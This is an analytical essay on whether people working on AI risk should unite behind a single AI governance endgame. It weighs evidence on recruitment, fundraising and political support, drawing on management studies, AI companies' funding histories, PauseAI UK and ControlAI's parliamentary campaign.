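# Committing to one clear AI endgame: what it does for mobilization and coordination, and what it costs

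## What does it mean to commit to one AI endgame?

AI governance is the effort to decide who may build advanced AI systems, under what rules, and how to enforce them. Part of the field works on the worst possible outcomes: people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves, states go to war over the technology, or a small group uses it to seize power permanently. Much of that work concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who fear superintelligence disagree about what the world should do.

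Proposals for how to handle advanced AI differ a great deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research and the scale of AI training. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, published "Plan A", a year-by-year account of how the same two countries could delay superintelligence to 2040. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want neither of these for now. They want governments to build up the staff, information and legal powers to act well later, whatever happens. Some people in the field see this variety as a weakness and want everyone to unite behind one goal, while others see it as a protection.

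### Endgames and theories of victory

*AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (2024), an essay by Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock for the research group Convergence Analysis, defines an endgame as a lasting state of the world with only "negligible" existential risk from AI. It has to last forever, or at least give people enough time to plan humanity's future with care. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. The essay defines a theory of victory as an endgame together with a plausible account of how to reach it.

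They insist on "negligible" because small risks add up. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year and never falls, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, and through a thousand years less than one in 20,000. Their benchmark, an expected time to failure of several hundred or thousand years, is looser than it sounds, because at a constant yearly risk, an expected thousand years to failure still leaves nearly a one-in-ten chance of failure in the first century.

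They say an endgame should be safe and also leave humanity free to change its mind later, so a secure but dismal future fails. The strategy for reaching it has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily and at once. It also has to make clear what people should do, so hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier doesn't qualify.

People who commit to the same endgame can still strongly oppose each other's strategies for reaching it. After 1945, both Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein wanted a world authority to control nuclear weapons. Russell thought the United States could use its temporary monopoly to impose one, by fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Einstein rejected preventive war and argued for a federation that the Soviet bloc might eventually join.

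Katzke and Bullock discuss three candidates for AI.

- Under a moratorium, states agree to stop AI development past some threshold indefinitely, and enforce the limit by controlling access to computing power. This removes the danger at its source and leaves weaker AI available. The trouble is that every capable actor has to comply, and each has strong reasons not to.
- An "AI Leviathan" is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency that uses one, with the power to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. It would ease the enforcement problem that a moratorium faces. But a mistake in its design might be impossible to undo, and the whole idea presupposes that somebody can control the system in the first place.
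- Defensive acceleration, a term from the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, means speeding up technologies that protect people and holding back those that help attackers, until defence stays ahead for good. Private firms have little commercial reason to keep to that order. It is also often unclear in advance which side a technology will favour.

They do not choose among these, and they suggest that defensive acceleration might work better alongside a moratorium than alone. The list is also incomplete. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine visions that differ in how much governments take part, how centralized AI development becomes and how the great powers relate.

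A campaigner who asks people to unite against the race to superintelligence has not yet told them which endgame they would be supporting, because several fit that description. Katzke and Bullock propose an indefinite moratorium. Scher and colleagues propose a halt that lasts until AI development can go ahead without the risks they describe. Plan A allows AI to keep advancing under a ceiling that rises by agreement, pauses around the level of top human experts, and moves on to superintelligence only after that pause.

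### The argument and the reply

The case for committing to one endgame bundles together several claims, and each could be true or false without the others:

1. A single vivid goal attracts talent, because people join more readily when they can picture what their work is for.
2. It attracts money, because donors can see what they are paying for.
3. It wins political support, because voters and lawmakers rally to one clear demand more easily than to a list of modest ones.
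4. It aligns actors, because organisations with the same destination choose actions that fit together.

Each claim is also a comparison between committing to one endgame and following a hedged strategy, which supports several possible endgames or keeps options open. If a hedged programme recruited just as many people, the claim about talent would be false, even though vivid goals do attract people.

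Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote small parts of Plan A, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that officials who intend to react to events as they come up still need to know what they are aiming for, and that hardly anyone can picture what AI going well would look like. He offers the plan as a minimum standard. Anyone who proposes a data-centre ban, or looser safety rules to keep up with China, should have to explain where that policy leads and whether the outcome is at least as good as Plan A's. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that political change comes in crises and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. These arguments support having a worked-out goal, but they give much less reason for everyone to have the same one, since a minimum standard invites competing plans.

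Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI claims in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026) that talking bluntly to lawmakers about extinction works, and that cautious groups held back from doing so. Commenters dispute his evidence.

Winter and Bullock (Charlie Bullock, not the Justin Bullock of the 2024 essay) give a clear example of a hedged strategy. They want governments to hire experts, test AI models, protect whistleblowers and require AI companies to report on their models, because they think this preparation helps whether AI development ends up in a state-run project or stays open and decentralized. They think governments should spend almost without limit on it, so hedging can be a serious commitment. The position isn't fringe, at least in teaching, since *Visions of Victory*, a unit in BlueDot's AI safety course, starts students on *Radical Optionality* and lists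 Katzke and Bullock's essay as optional reading. But the strategy prepares governments to act without describing the world they should aim for, and advocates of a single goal expect that it won't inspire recruits or voters.

The objection to committing to one endgame is that it impairs a group's judgement. People who have joined an effort for one goal have reasons to keep their doubts about it to themselves. Their colleagues believe in it, their donors paid for it, and their own standing depends on it. So the group suppresses doubt and learns late, or never, that it picked the wrong goal or that the world has changed.

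Uncertainty is a separate objection to committing to one endgame. A reader commenting on Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* doubted both that a single safety plan could exist and that it would be desirable, given how complex and uncertain the problem is. Someone who disagrees and thinks a ban is clearly the best bet today could still fear that a movement built around a ban would be slow to recognize evidence against it. The worry also applies to law. Winter and Bullock point out that regulatory regimes are more persistent than people expect, so a government that commits early to one approach may find it difficult and costly to change course.

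The argument and the reply can both be true. A shared goal could bring a movement people and money and also make it slow to correct itself. The dispute would then be about how large each effect is and when it starts.

The claimed benefits are of two kinds. Attracting talent, money and political support is mobilization, which means getting people and resources to join an effort. Aligning actors is coordination, which means getting those who have already joined to choose actions that fit together. Either can happen without the other. In *Which Side of the AI Safety Community Are You In?* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls that the 2023 public statement on extinction risk was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whom he counts among those racing to superintelligence, and also by people who want nobody to race. The signatories shared a worry but kept working towards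 opposite ends. Conversely, two research groups that split the work of designing a treaty's inspections coordinate without recruiting anyone. When the actors are rival companies or states, even a shared goal may not be enough for coordination, because each may gain by leaving the burden to the others.

### Four things an organisation can commit to

"Commitment" is ambiguous as well. An organisation can commit to a public message about what it wants, or to an internal plan for what its staff work towards. It can also commit money and working hours. Or it can make a binding promise that is hard to back out of, such as a contract, a rule in its charter or, for a state, a law or treaty.

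Some of these commitments are harder to reverse than others. Staff can rewrite an internal plan in an afternoon if they are willing to. A public message is harder to change because outsiders remember it and may have joined because of it. Last year's budget is already spent, but next year's can go elsewhere. A binding promise is meant to be hard to reverse. So an argument that one kind of commitment is valuable or harmful may have little bearing on the others.

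An organization can commit its public message and resources to one endgame while leaving its own next steps open, as the AI Futures Project did. Its *AI 2040* (2026) presents Plan A as what should happen, "a recommendation, not a prediction", and the scenario took most of the team's working time for a year. But the team wrote that, beyond responding to comments, it was not sure what it would do after publication. Publishing the scenario also did not bind anyone to follow Plan A.

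The team also hedges on policy. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. For people who work in policy, Kokotajlo recommends incremental measures, including chip tracking, limits on how companies divide their computing power, whistleblower protections and more AI expertise in government. The last two are also on Winter and Bullock's list, so a team with one of the most detailed endgames available recommends some of the same present work as people who decline to choose one.

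Tegmark describes a similar deliberate split between a fixed message and an open plan. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence does not define its terms as a law would. He explains that the aim was to settle the public demand first and to word laws and safety standards once the political will exists. Leaving the plan open makes it easier for people with different plans to sign, but it also postpones their disagreements.

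An organisation can publish a careful plan and, without intending to, end up with a much cruder commitment in public. Plan A is a long scenario with more than a dozen supplements. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expected most people who discussed it to reduce it to a few sentences, with "slow down AI" at the top. In its headline, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a call to slow the race to superintelligence.

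### When to go "all in"

Katzke and Bullock claim that working towards a positive goal has two benefits. The first is strategic clarity, because it is generally easier to work out how to bring about one outcome than how to avoid several. They compare this to a beginner at chess, who can learn the London System, a standard arrangement of pieces, instead of learning to avoid every opening trap separately. The second is that actors are less likely to work against each other. A measure against one threat may undermine work on another, and organisations may be pursuing incompatible theories of victory without knowing it. For example, according to Delaney and colleagues, increasing America's lead over China in AI looks less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. A group that lobbies for a bigger lead may therefore be working against a group that wants such a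 balance.

Katzke and Bullock argue for these benefits without measuring them, for example by comparing organisations with and without a stated endgame. Their chess analogy makes the case look stronger than it is, because players have tried the London System in countless games under fixed rules, whereas nobody has yet reached an AI endgame by any route. Organisations could also gain clarity without agreeing on an endgame, since each could state its own goal, and groups might get in each other's way less simply because they knew one another's aims. Katzke and Bullock ask only that actors make their preferred theories of victory explicit and, when appropriate, public.

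They advise caution about commitment. While no theory of victory is clearly preferable, they lean towards interventions that serve several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening governance organisations, because these keep more options open. If few or no such interventions exist, they say, it may be better to "go all in" on one theory or a small group of compatible ones. They expect a robust theory of victory to be a set of conditionals, with different endgames for different scenarios.

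By Katzke and Bullock's rule, the case for going all in looks weak at present, because Delaney and colleagues find that some objectives, such as better cybersecurity at AI developers, are desirable across almost all of their nine visions. An advocate of a ban can answer that measures acceptable to every vision may be too weak to achieve any of them, and that the years spent on them are wasted. The rule does not settle this dispute, because it depends only on whether such measures exist, not on whether they would be enough.

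## Does a vivid single goal attract talent and money?

The claim that one vivid goal mobilises people can mean that it persuades people to join, persuades donors and investors to provide money, or makes those who have already joined work harder. Most research on vivid goals studies people who have already joined, so it offers only indirect evidence about recruitment and fundraising.

### Vivid goals and better work

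The best direct evidence comes from management research. In *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014) studied how leaders' words about an organisation's ultimate goal affect its performance. In their terms, a vision describes the future the organisation wants and can contain images, meaning people, objects and actions that anyone could see. Values are abstract standards such as "integrity" or "innovation". They predicted that organisations would do best when leaders used many image-based words and named few values.

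They reason that image-based words give staff the same mental picture of the goal, since people largely agree on what a laughing child looks like, whereas "enjoyment" could mean many things. Staff who share a picture would coordinate better, because they would fill gaps in their instructions in the same way and see how other people depend on their work. Better coordination would then improve the work, especially where specialists rely on one another.

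Naming many values breaks this chain in two places. First, staff may attach different meanings to the same picture. If the head of a toy company talks of making children laugh but also lists customer service, outstanding performance and product quality as values, one employee will take the laughing child to stand for service and another for quality. Second, values guide how people do their work, so colleagues who prioritize different values may work in conflicting ways. A physician who puts efficiency first may write hasty discharge instructions that a nurse trying to give the best possible care then has to follow.

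Carton and colleagues tested the prediction on hospitals in California. Of the state's 332 short-term acute care hospitals, 151 had an identifiable vision statement on their websites. Two coders scored the imagery in each statement, and the researchers counted the values each hospital listed. To check that websites reflect how leaders talk, they also interviewed 34 senior managers from various industries and found that those with image-rich statements used more images in conversation. They measured performance by the share of heart attack patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who were not readmitted within 30 days. The main result rests on the 92 of the 151 hospitals that had complete data on this measure.

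Among hospitals that listed a single value, more imagery in the vision was associated with fewer readmissions. The association weakened as hospitals listed more values, with a slope of 0.037 at one value and 0.021 at three, and it was not statistically significant at five or more. A hospital with one value and imagery one standard deviation above average had about two fewer readmitted heart attack patients a year, which would come to about 600 across the state. Few hospitals fit this description. On average, they listed 4.9 values and used about sixteen abstract words in their visions for every image-based one.

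This study can't show that the wording caused the difference in performance, because a well-run hospital may both write a better statement and treat its patients better. The study controlled for the previous year's performance, hospital size, the chief executive's tenure and several signs of reputation. Performance in 2009 did not predict imagery in 2010, which makes it less likely that success led to better statements. But the study did not directly measure how able the leaders and staff were, or observe whether staff shared a goal or coordinated well.

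To fill these gaps, they ran an experiment in which 186 full-time employees worked online in 62 teams of three to design a toy. One member wrote the design, another improved it and chose materials within a budget, and the last finalised it. Some teams read a vision in which the company's toys "will be enjoyed by all of our customers". The others read that the toys "will make wide-eyed kids laugh and proud parents smile". Every team did the task once with a single company value and once with nine. Seven children aged 7 to 12 then rated how much they wanted to play with each toy, from 0 to 100. Designs that were impossible to build from the available materials scored zero.

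The vivid vision raised the rating by about 16 points when it was paired with one value. With nine values, the rating was about 3 points lower, which was not a significant difference. The researchers assigned the visions at random, so it is reasonable to attribute the gain to the wording, and the gain is large for a change of a few words.

The evidence for the chain of causes is much weaker than the evidence for the gain. The researchers measured a shared goal by counting the goal-related words that several members of a team wrote down, and coordination by how well the team stayed within budget. The correlation between the two was only 0.06, and each had a correlation of only 0.08 with the quality of the toy. A statistical test did detect an effect along the whole chain when there was one value, but it was 0.09, with a confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.88. If that figure is on the same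 100-point scale as the ratings, the chain explains very little of the 16-point gain.

Something else probably explains most of the vivid vision's advantage. Carton and colleagues mention emotion as a possibility, since "laugh" is more stirring than "enjoy". The vision may also have reminded designers that they were making something for children, who then judged the results. The researchers looked for signs that teams had treated it as a narrower instruction and found none, and the advantage disappeared with nine values even though the words about kids were still there. But the study compared only one pair of visions, so it's hard to rule out that the reminder about children mattered.

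This evidence is weaker for AI endgames than it seems. Nobody in either study was deciding whether to join. The studies also used goals that no employee would dispute, whereas people who work on AI risk disagree about whether a ban on superintelligence is feasible or wise.

A single goal also need not be vivid. An international ban on superintelligence is one goal, but it is hard to picture because it consists of something not happening. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is much easier to picture because it describes events year by year, but it contains a long list of measures. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, Carton contrasts NASA's goal of putting a man on the moon with the vaguer purpose of "advancing science", and says the moon landing felt closer to people's everyday work. He also grants that thinking about the future in general terms leaves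 room to adapt, so a campaigner who follows his advice gives up some flexibility.

### Why focus might motivate staff

Economists have offered reasons for focus that don't depend on imagery. In *Benefits of Narrow Business Strategies*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1990) begin by asking why some companies turn down profitable business. A&P, once the largest grocery chain in the United States, kept to cheap food while its rivals profited from selling other things. One of its divisional presidents explained that "tangents tend to hurt the food operation". It isn't obvious why other product lines would hurt the food business if a separate team could run them.

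Their answer concerns what employees expect to happen to their own ideas. An employee may find an improvement if she makes an effort, but her company can't write a contract that pays for effort. It can only promise her a bonus for an idea it uses. Let *d* be what the effort costs her, *P* the chance that it produces an idea, and *g* what the idea is worth to the company. The effort is worthwhile whenever *Pg* is greater than *d*. She will make it if the bonus is at least *d/P*, which the company can afford because *g* is greater than *d/P*.

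Now suppose the company takes on another activity, and with probability *q* somebody there has an idea that would also work for her activity. The company is tempted to use that idea even if it is worse, because then it owes her no bonus. She can expect a bonus only if she succeeds and there is no such idea, so the bonus has to rise to *d/(P(1 − q))*. Say her effort costs her *d* = 40 and has a *P* = 50% chance of yielding an idea worth 100. In the narrow company, a bonus of 80 is enough. If *q* is 30%, the broader company would have to promise about 114. She knows it would never pay more than the idea is worth, so she doesn't try.

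The same problem arises when two unrelated activities draw on one limited budget. If the company can fund only one idea even when both employees succeed, each has less reason to work on hers. Renegotiating the bonus afterwards doesn't help much, since a company with several ideas to choose from can bargain each employee down. By staying narrow, the company assures its staff that it won't replace their ideas with somebody else's, and they can believe this because outsiders seldom know the business well enough to supply a substitute.

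An organisation working on AI risk could face the same problem. A researcher who spends a year working out how to verify a treaty needs to believe her employer will still want one when she finishes. Her reward may be influence or professional credit instead of a bonus, but it still depends on somebody using the work. If her employer backs several endgames, she has to worry that the money will go to a different one.

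This argument supports focused organisations much better than it supports a focused field. A group that drafts treaties, a group that does technical research and a group that prepares governments for emergencies can each give their staff this assurance without agreeing on anything. The exception is when they all depend on the same funder, who may be tempted to drop one group's work for another's. Rotemberg and Saloner also don't expect narrowness to suit every company. They predict it for companies that depend on employees' innovations, and mention Indian Head Mills, a textile company that succeeded by making a range of fabrics without committing to any of them.

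### Who joins a leader with strong beliefs

The model above takes the staff as given, whereas Van den Steen (2005), in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision*, examines who joins. He defines vision as a strong belief about the right course of action, so a manager can have vision without being able to describe a goal vividly. A manager with vision attracts employees with similar beliefs through the labour market. The resulting agreement gives the organisation a direction and affects how easily it can motivate and coordinate its staff.

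It's easy to see how this would work for AI. Someone who believes a ban is the only way to avoid catastrophe would expect to accomplish a lot under a director who is certain to pursue one. Someone who thinks a ban is hopeless would expect to waste several years there, and applies elsewhere. The director ends up with a team that agrees on the main question, and nobody has had to persuade anybody. (A like-minded team also tends to overlook the same things.)

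But sorting moves people between employers without adding to the total. A director who commits to a ban gains believers and loses doubters. That can work well when one organisation does it, because the doubters can move to an employer whose outlook suits them and keep working on AI risk. If the whole field commits to a ban, the doubters may have to leave it. Whether unity adds talent then depends on whether more outsiders would join for this goal than insiders would leave over it. Van den Steen's argument gives no reason to expect that more would join than leave, and the balance could easily differ from one endgame to another.

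### What a mission is worth in hiring

*Putting a Price on Mission* (Kim and Lee, 2026) provides direct evidence on hiring, though for social missions in general. It uses detailed records of startups recruiting full-time employees. Startups oriented towards social responsibility attracted more initial interest, especially from women, and candidates were more likely to accept their offers. Kim and Lee estimate that candidates with more than one offer would give up 13–18.5% of their annual salary to work for such a company, or roughly $20,000 to $28,000 on a salary of $150,000.

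This is better evidence on recruitment than anything in the hospital or toy studies, because the candidates were choosing real jobs. It makes the general claim that a mission attracts talent quite credible. But the study compared employers with and without a social orientation, so it doesn't show that the mission should be narrow. A candidate who wants AI to go well might accept the same pay cut from a group with five possible endgames as from a group with one. Once hired, people at the socially oriented startups stayed no longer than other hires and were no more satisfied with their jobs. For a movement that needs people for ten years, retention matters as much as the number who sign up.

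A mission may still improve the work of those who choose it. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, summarises a study in *The Accounting Review* in which people who chose a job with a social mission for 20% less pay outperformed better-paid people doing the same job. Because they chose the job, the difference may come more from who picks such work than from the mission's effect on them. That may not matter to an employer, because offering a mission and modest pay would then be a cheap way to find motivated people.

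Able people also accept lower pay for reasons other than a company's mission. According to *Study finds talented scientists and engineers join technology startups* (2023), a summary of research from the University of Illinois and ESMT Berlin, talented people with science and engineering doctorates join startups for love of the job despite the lower pay. An AI company with hard problems and a lot of computing power could attract such people whatever its mission. A mission might even put some candidates off a young company, if they take it as a sign that the business is unlikely to succeed. So if a company with a mission hires well, that alone doesn't show that the mission was the reason.

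### OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic

OpenAI is a useful case because it kept its mission while changing what it offered investors. It began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted advanced AI to benefit all of humanity, and its founders announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it said it needed billions of dollars for computing power and talent, and it set up a company that could pay investors a capped return and give employees a financial stake. Microsoft invested $1 billion within months. The prospect of a return is a more likely explanation for the jump in funding than the mission, which had not changed.

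OpenAI's mission probably helped it recruit its first researchers, who had offers from much richer companies. But pay mattered from the start. In 2016 the nonprofit paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million.

The mission was also broad enough that people with incompatible plans could share it. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes an ideological dispute behind Sutskever's attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023. Sutskever saw OpenAI as a nonprofit and wanted to hold back development that might endanger the public, while Altman wanted a profit-oriented company. They had worked under the same mission for about eight years. A narrower mission might have exposed the disagreement earlier, but also led one of them to leave.

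Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, has a very narrow goal. *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, quotes the company's website as naming one goal, a safe superintelligence, and traces the company's funding. It raised $1 billion at a $5 billion valuation within three months of its founding, and reportedly another $2 billion in March 2025. The data firm PitchBook put the total at $7 billion by the summer of 2026. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia also took a stake. Neither company disclosed the amount, but press reports put it at $5 billion.

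At the time of that deal, the company had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). LinkedIn showed 33 employees in July, and in August Globes reported that Sutskever had hired more than 50. Even at 50, the $7 billion comes to $140 million per employee.

A company with a single goal can raise money on this scale, but it's much harder to show that the goal attracted the money, because Sutskever's fame could also explain it. 智东西 cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes the high valuation to the company's outstanding reputation. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced the investment, he praised Sutskever's record going back to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the current AI boom. Mira Murati, a similar founder who had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised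 about $2 billion in 2025 without a single goal. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, had not yet released a product and described its aims far more broadly.

Nvidia had other reasons to invest too. It agreed to the deal after a close look at Safe Superintelligence's secret research, which the company announced had "reached the point where our research is worth scaling". Globes expects Nvidia to get its investment back when the company buys its chips. Safe Superintelligence expects the deal to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, which might attract researchers who want to run large experiments.

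The single goal may have helped indirectly, by giving the founders a reason not to sell anything in the meantime. A researcher who joins can hope not to be reassigned to a product such as a chatbot, which is the kind of assurance Rotemberg and Saloner have in mind. That assurance may not last, since some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, according to Globes. The small headcount doesn't show how attractive the goal is to researchers, because the founders wanted a small team. The number of people who applied, or who turned down better-paid offers to join, would be more informative.

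Anthropic is the strongest counterexample to the idea that mobilising people and money on a large scale requires a single endgame. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) the company described its safety research as a portfolio, meant to be useful whether making advanced AI safe turned out to be fairly easy, very hard or impossible. In the last case, Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm. With this hedged strategy, it still built a large research staff and raised $13 billion in a single round in September 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, gave 19 November 2026 as the date of its stock market listing.

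Most of those investors presumably wanted a share of the revenue from Anthropic's Claude models and cared little about how it divided its research. Its record therefore shows that a company can hedge its research and still raise plenty of capital, but not that hedging attracts capital. Anthropic's public message was also simple, that somebody careful should be at the frontier of AI. The hedging was part of the plan behind that message, and Anthropic never used it to excite recruits.

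### Campaign groups with one demand

A campaign group can't offer shares, large computers or high salaries, so it has to rely more on its goal to attract people. PauseAI UK is named after its main demand, a global pause on AI development under an international safety agency. Its organisers value the name partly because it makes the demand hard to weaken.

The group has attracted people. By early 2025 its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 it co-organised a march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies that drew about 300. It also gained a deputy director and volunteers who started local groups around the country. Its organisers estimate, very roughly, that attendance at its protests has doubled every seven months.

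Part of that growth came from a different message. The march's other main organiser was Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already does, and the two groups were present in about equal numbers. PauseAI's share was therefore nearer 150 people, still about three times its earlier record. Its organisers expect progress in AI, rather than their goal, to make people worried, and they see the group's well-known name as a way for worried people to find it. They keep the demand fixed but the reasons for joining broad, because job losses and autonomous weapons move many people more than extinction does.

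Money has been much harder to come by. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI's global organisation had covered all of this but could continue only until the end of June 2026, and the British group had no funding lined up after that. By the last weeks before the deadline, its appeal had raised about £5,000 from individuals, or about 5% of a year's costs. This doesn't show that the goal fails to appeal to donors, because the group had not sought independent donations before PauseAI asked its national chapters to fund themselves. But no donor had stepped in to cover the gap, despite two conferences, a record-breaking march and a growing number of volunteers.

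*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an October 2025 forum post, suggests the same pattern across the field. It divides work on AI risk into efforts to stop the race to superintelligence by international agreement (Plan 1) and efforts to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues (Plan 2). The author's impression is that far more money goes to Plan 2, but the post gives no figures. The author also favours Plan 1 and doesn't count most AI policy work towards it, which makes the gap look wider. The author is unsure why the gap exists, but suggests that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, might not want Plan 1 or might feel uncomfortable with a position so far from the political mainstream.

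If the impression is right, it counts against the simple claim that donors pay for clarity, because "stop the race" is a very clear demand. It doesn't show that donors prefer hedging, because Plan 2 is a rival plan rather than a hedge, and AI companies have commercial reasons to fund some of it. More likely, a few funders supply much of the money, and their opinions about a particular endgame matter more than how vivid it is. A group whose goal they reject may struggle even if many people attend its marches.

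*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that if so little money goes to stopping the race, an extra donation there may do more good, even in the view of someone who puts more hope in Plan 2. This argument supports funding the group with the single demand, but it relies on treating the field as a portfolio, so a donor who accepted it would move money back once stopping the race was no longer neglected.

### Talent and money compared

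The case is stronger for talent than for money. Candidates will give up a noticeable part of their salary for a mission, and an organisation with a clear goal can more easily find people who share it and assure them that their work will be used. A field of focused organisations that disagree with one another can have these advantages too, and it can also employ people whom a single endgame would drive away. Nobody has shown that a united field would recruit more people, and Van den Steen's sorting argument gives some reason to doubt it.

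The evidence that a single goal helps attract money is poor. The largest sums went to companies with famous founders, promising research and a chance of large profits, whether their plans were narrow or hedged. Groups funded by donations depend so much on what a few funders believe that PauseAI UK's troubles are weak evidence about single goals in general. A campaign group could learn more at low cost by sending half its prospective donors an appeal built around one endgame and the other half an appeal that describes several, then comparing how much each raises.

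## Does one clear demand win political support?

A politician who likes a campaign's demand can sign a statement, vote for a bill or help turn the bill into law. Signing takes little effort, and only a law changes what an AI company may do. Campaigners mostly count signatures because those come first, so people can easily mistake a long list of signatures for a change in policy.

The best-documented test involving AI is ControlAI's campaign against superintelligence. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, describes a plan to make lawmakers and the public aware of the extinction risk, use their support to pass national bans, and eventually have a coalition of countries enforce an international prohibition with inspections and sanctions. So far the campaign has won many signatures in the UK and some parliamentary time, but it has not led to a law.

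### The same message to every lawmaker

ControlAI started without contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she and her colleagues approached members of both houses and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, briefed those who would meet them, and asked them to support a statement. They give every party the same message, partly because a politician who notices the story changing with the audience will stop trusting them. They ask lawmakers to take a public stance so that other politicians can see it. They want to create common knowledge, where lawmakers know about the risk and know that their colleagues know too.

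The statement cites experts and company heads on the risk of extinction and calls superintelligent systems a danger to national and global security. But it proposes only binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had already promised, and doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez says her team turned to the case for prohibition once parliamentarians understood the problem better. The signatures therefore show that politicians will sign a statement about the risk of extinction, but not how many of them want to prohibit superintelligence.

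García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers or their staff by May 2025, and 140 by February 2026. The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025 and reached 125 by 5 May 2026. Of those, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as more than 125.

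About half of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to support the campaign. That is a high rate for a message this grim, but the lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to it than the rest. The 125 supporters make up about 9% of the roughly 1,400 UK parliamentarians. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, so it had met at most about one in nine parliamentarians, and nobody knows how the others would respond.

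García Martínez also reports that recruitment sped up. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because signing felt risky when nobody else had done it. From ten to about 40 or 50, the number grew steadily as the team held more briefings. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some politicians the team had never contacted got involved. The totals partly fit this account. If half of about 160 briefings produced a signature, that explains about 80 of the 125 supporters, so the other 45 or so must have come by other routes.

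The evidence for a tipping point is thin. García Martínez doesn't say when the campaign reached 40 or 50 supporters, and she credits other causes too, including a scandal over sexualised deepfakes and the speed of AI progress. Forty or fifty supporters are also only about 3% of UK parliamentarians, far below the share at which experimental groups have switched to a new convention. Recruitment also seems to have slowed, from about 100 new supporters in the first year to about 25 in the next five months. By then, ControlAI may have been putting its effort into debates and bills, or it may have already signed up most of the politicians who were easy to persuade.

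### A comparison with eight other campaigns

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, assesses whether 125 signatures is a lot by comparing the campaign with eight others in the UK. The pair chose the eight for variety in method, size and political setting, and collected figures on how many supporters each recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on it. They also recorded the advantages each campaign had at the start, such as founders with political connections, celebrity supporters or a public that already cared.

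They find that ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. Only two of the eight matched that rate. The People's Pledge campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask demanded a binding climate law. They calculate that ControlAI recruited about 31 a year for each person working on parliamentary advocacy, and conclude that its briefings are among the most efficient methods in the group. They also stress that ControlAI had none of the advantages they looked for.

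The table gives their figures for seven of the campaigns. The last column divides the yearly total by their lowest and highest estimates of advocacy staff.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Advocacy staff | Supporters per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
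| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI's lead in efficiency is uncertain. Zero Hour's range includes ControlAI's figure, so the ranking depends on whether Zero Hour had one advocate or two. ControlAI's recruitment rate depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says briefings began in September, which would make the rate 75 a year. The totals also combine members of different legislatures. All 87 of the People's Pledge's supporters were MPs, while ControlAI had about 47 MPs after 16 months. The People's Pledge therefore recruited MPs, who can vote on a bill in the Commons, more than twice as fast.

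Signatures also represent different levels of commitment in different campaigns. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to almost nothing, and lgonza reasonably treats signing ControlAI's statement as a bigger commitment. But the Big Ask ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008, and Britain held the referendum that the People's Pledge wanted. Both campaigns had built support among the public as well as in Parliament.

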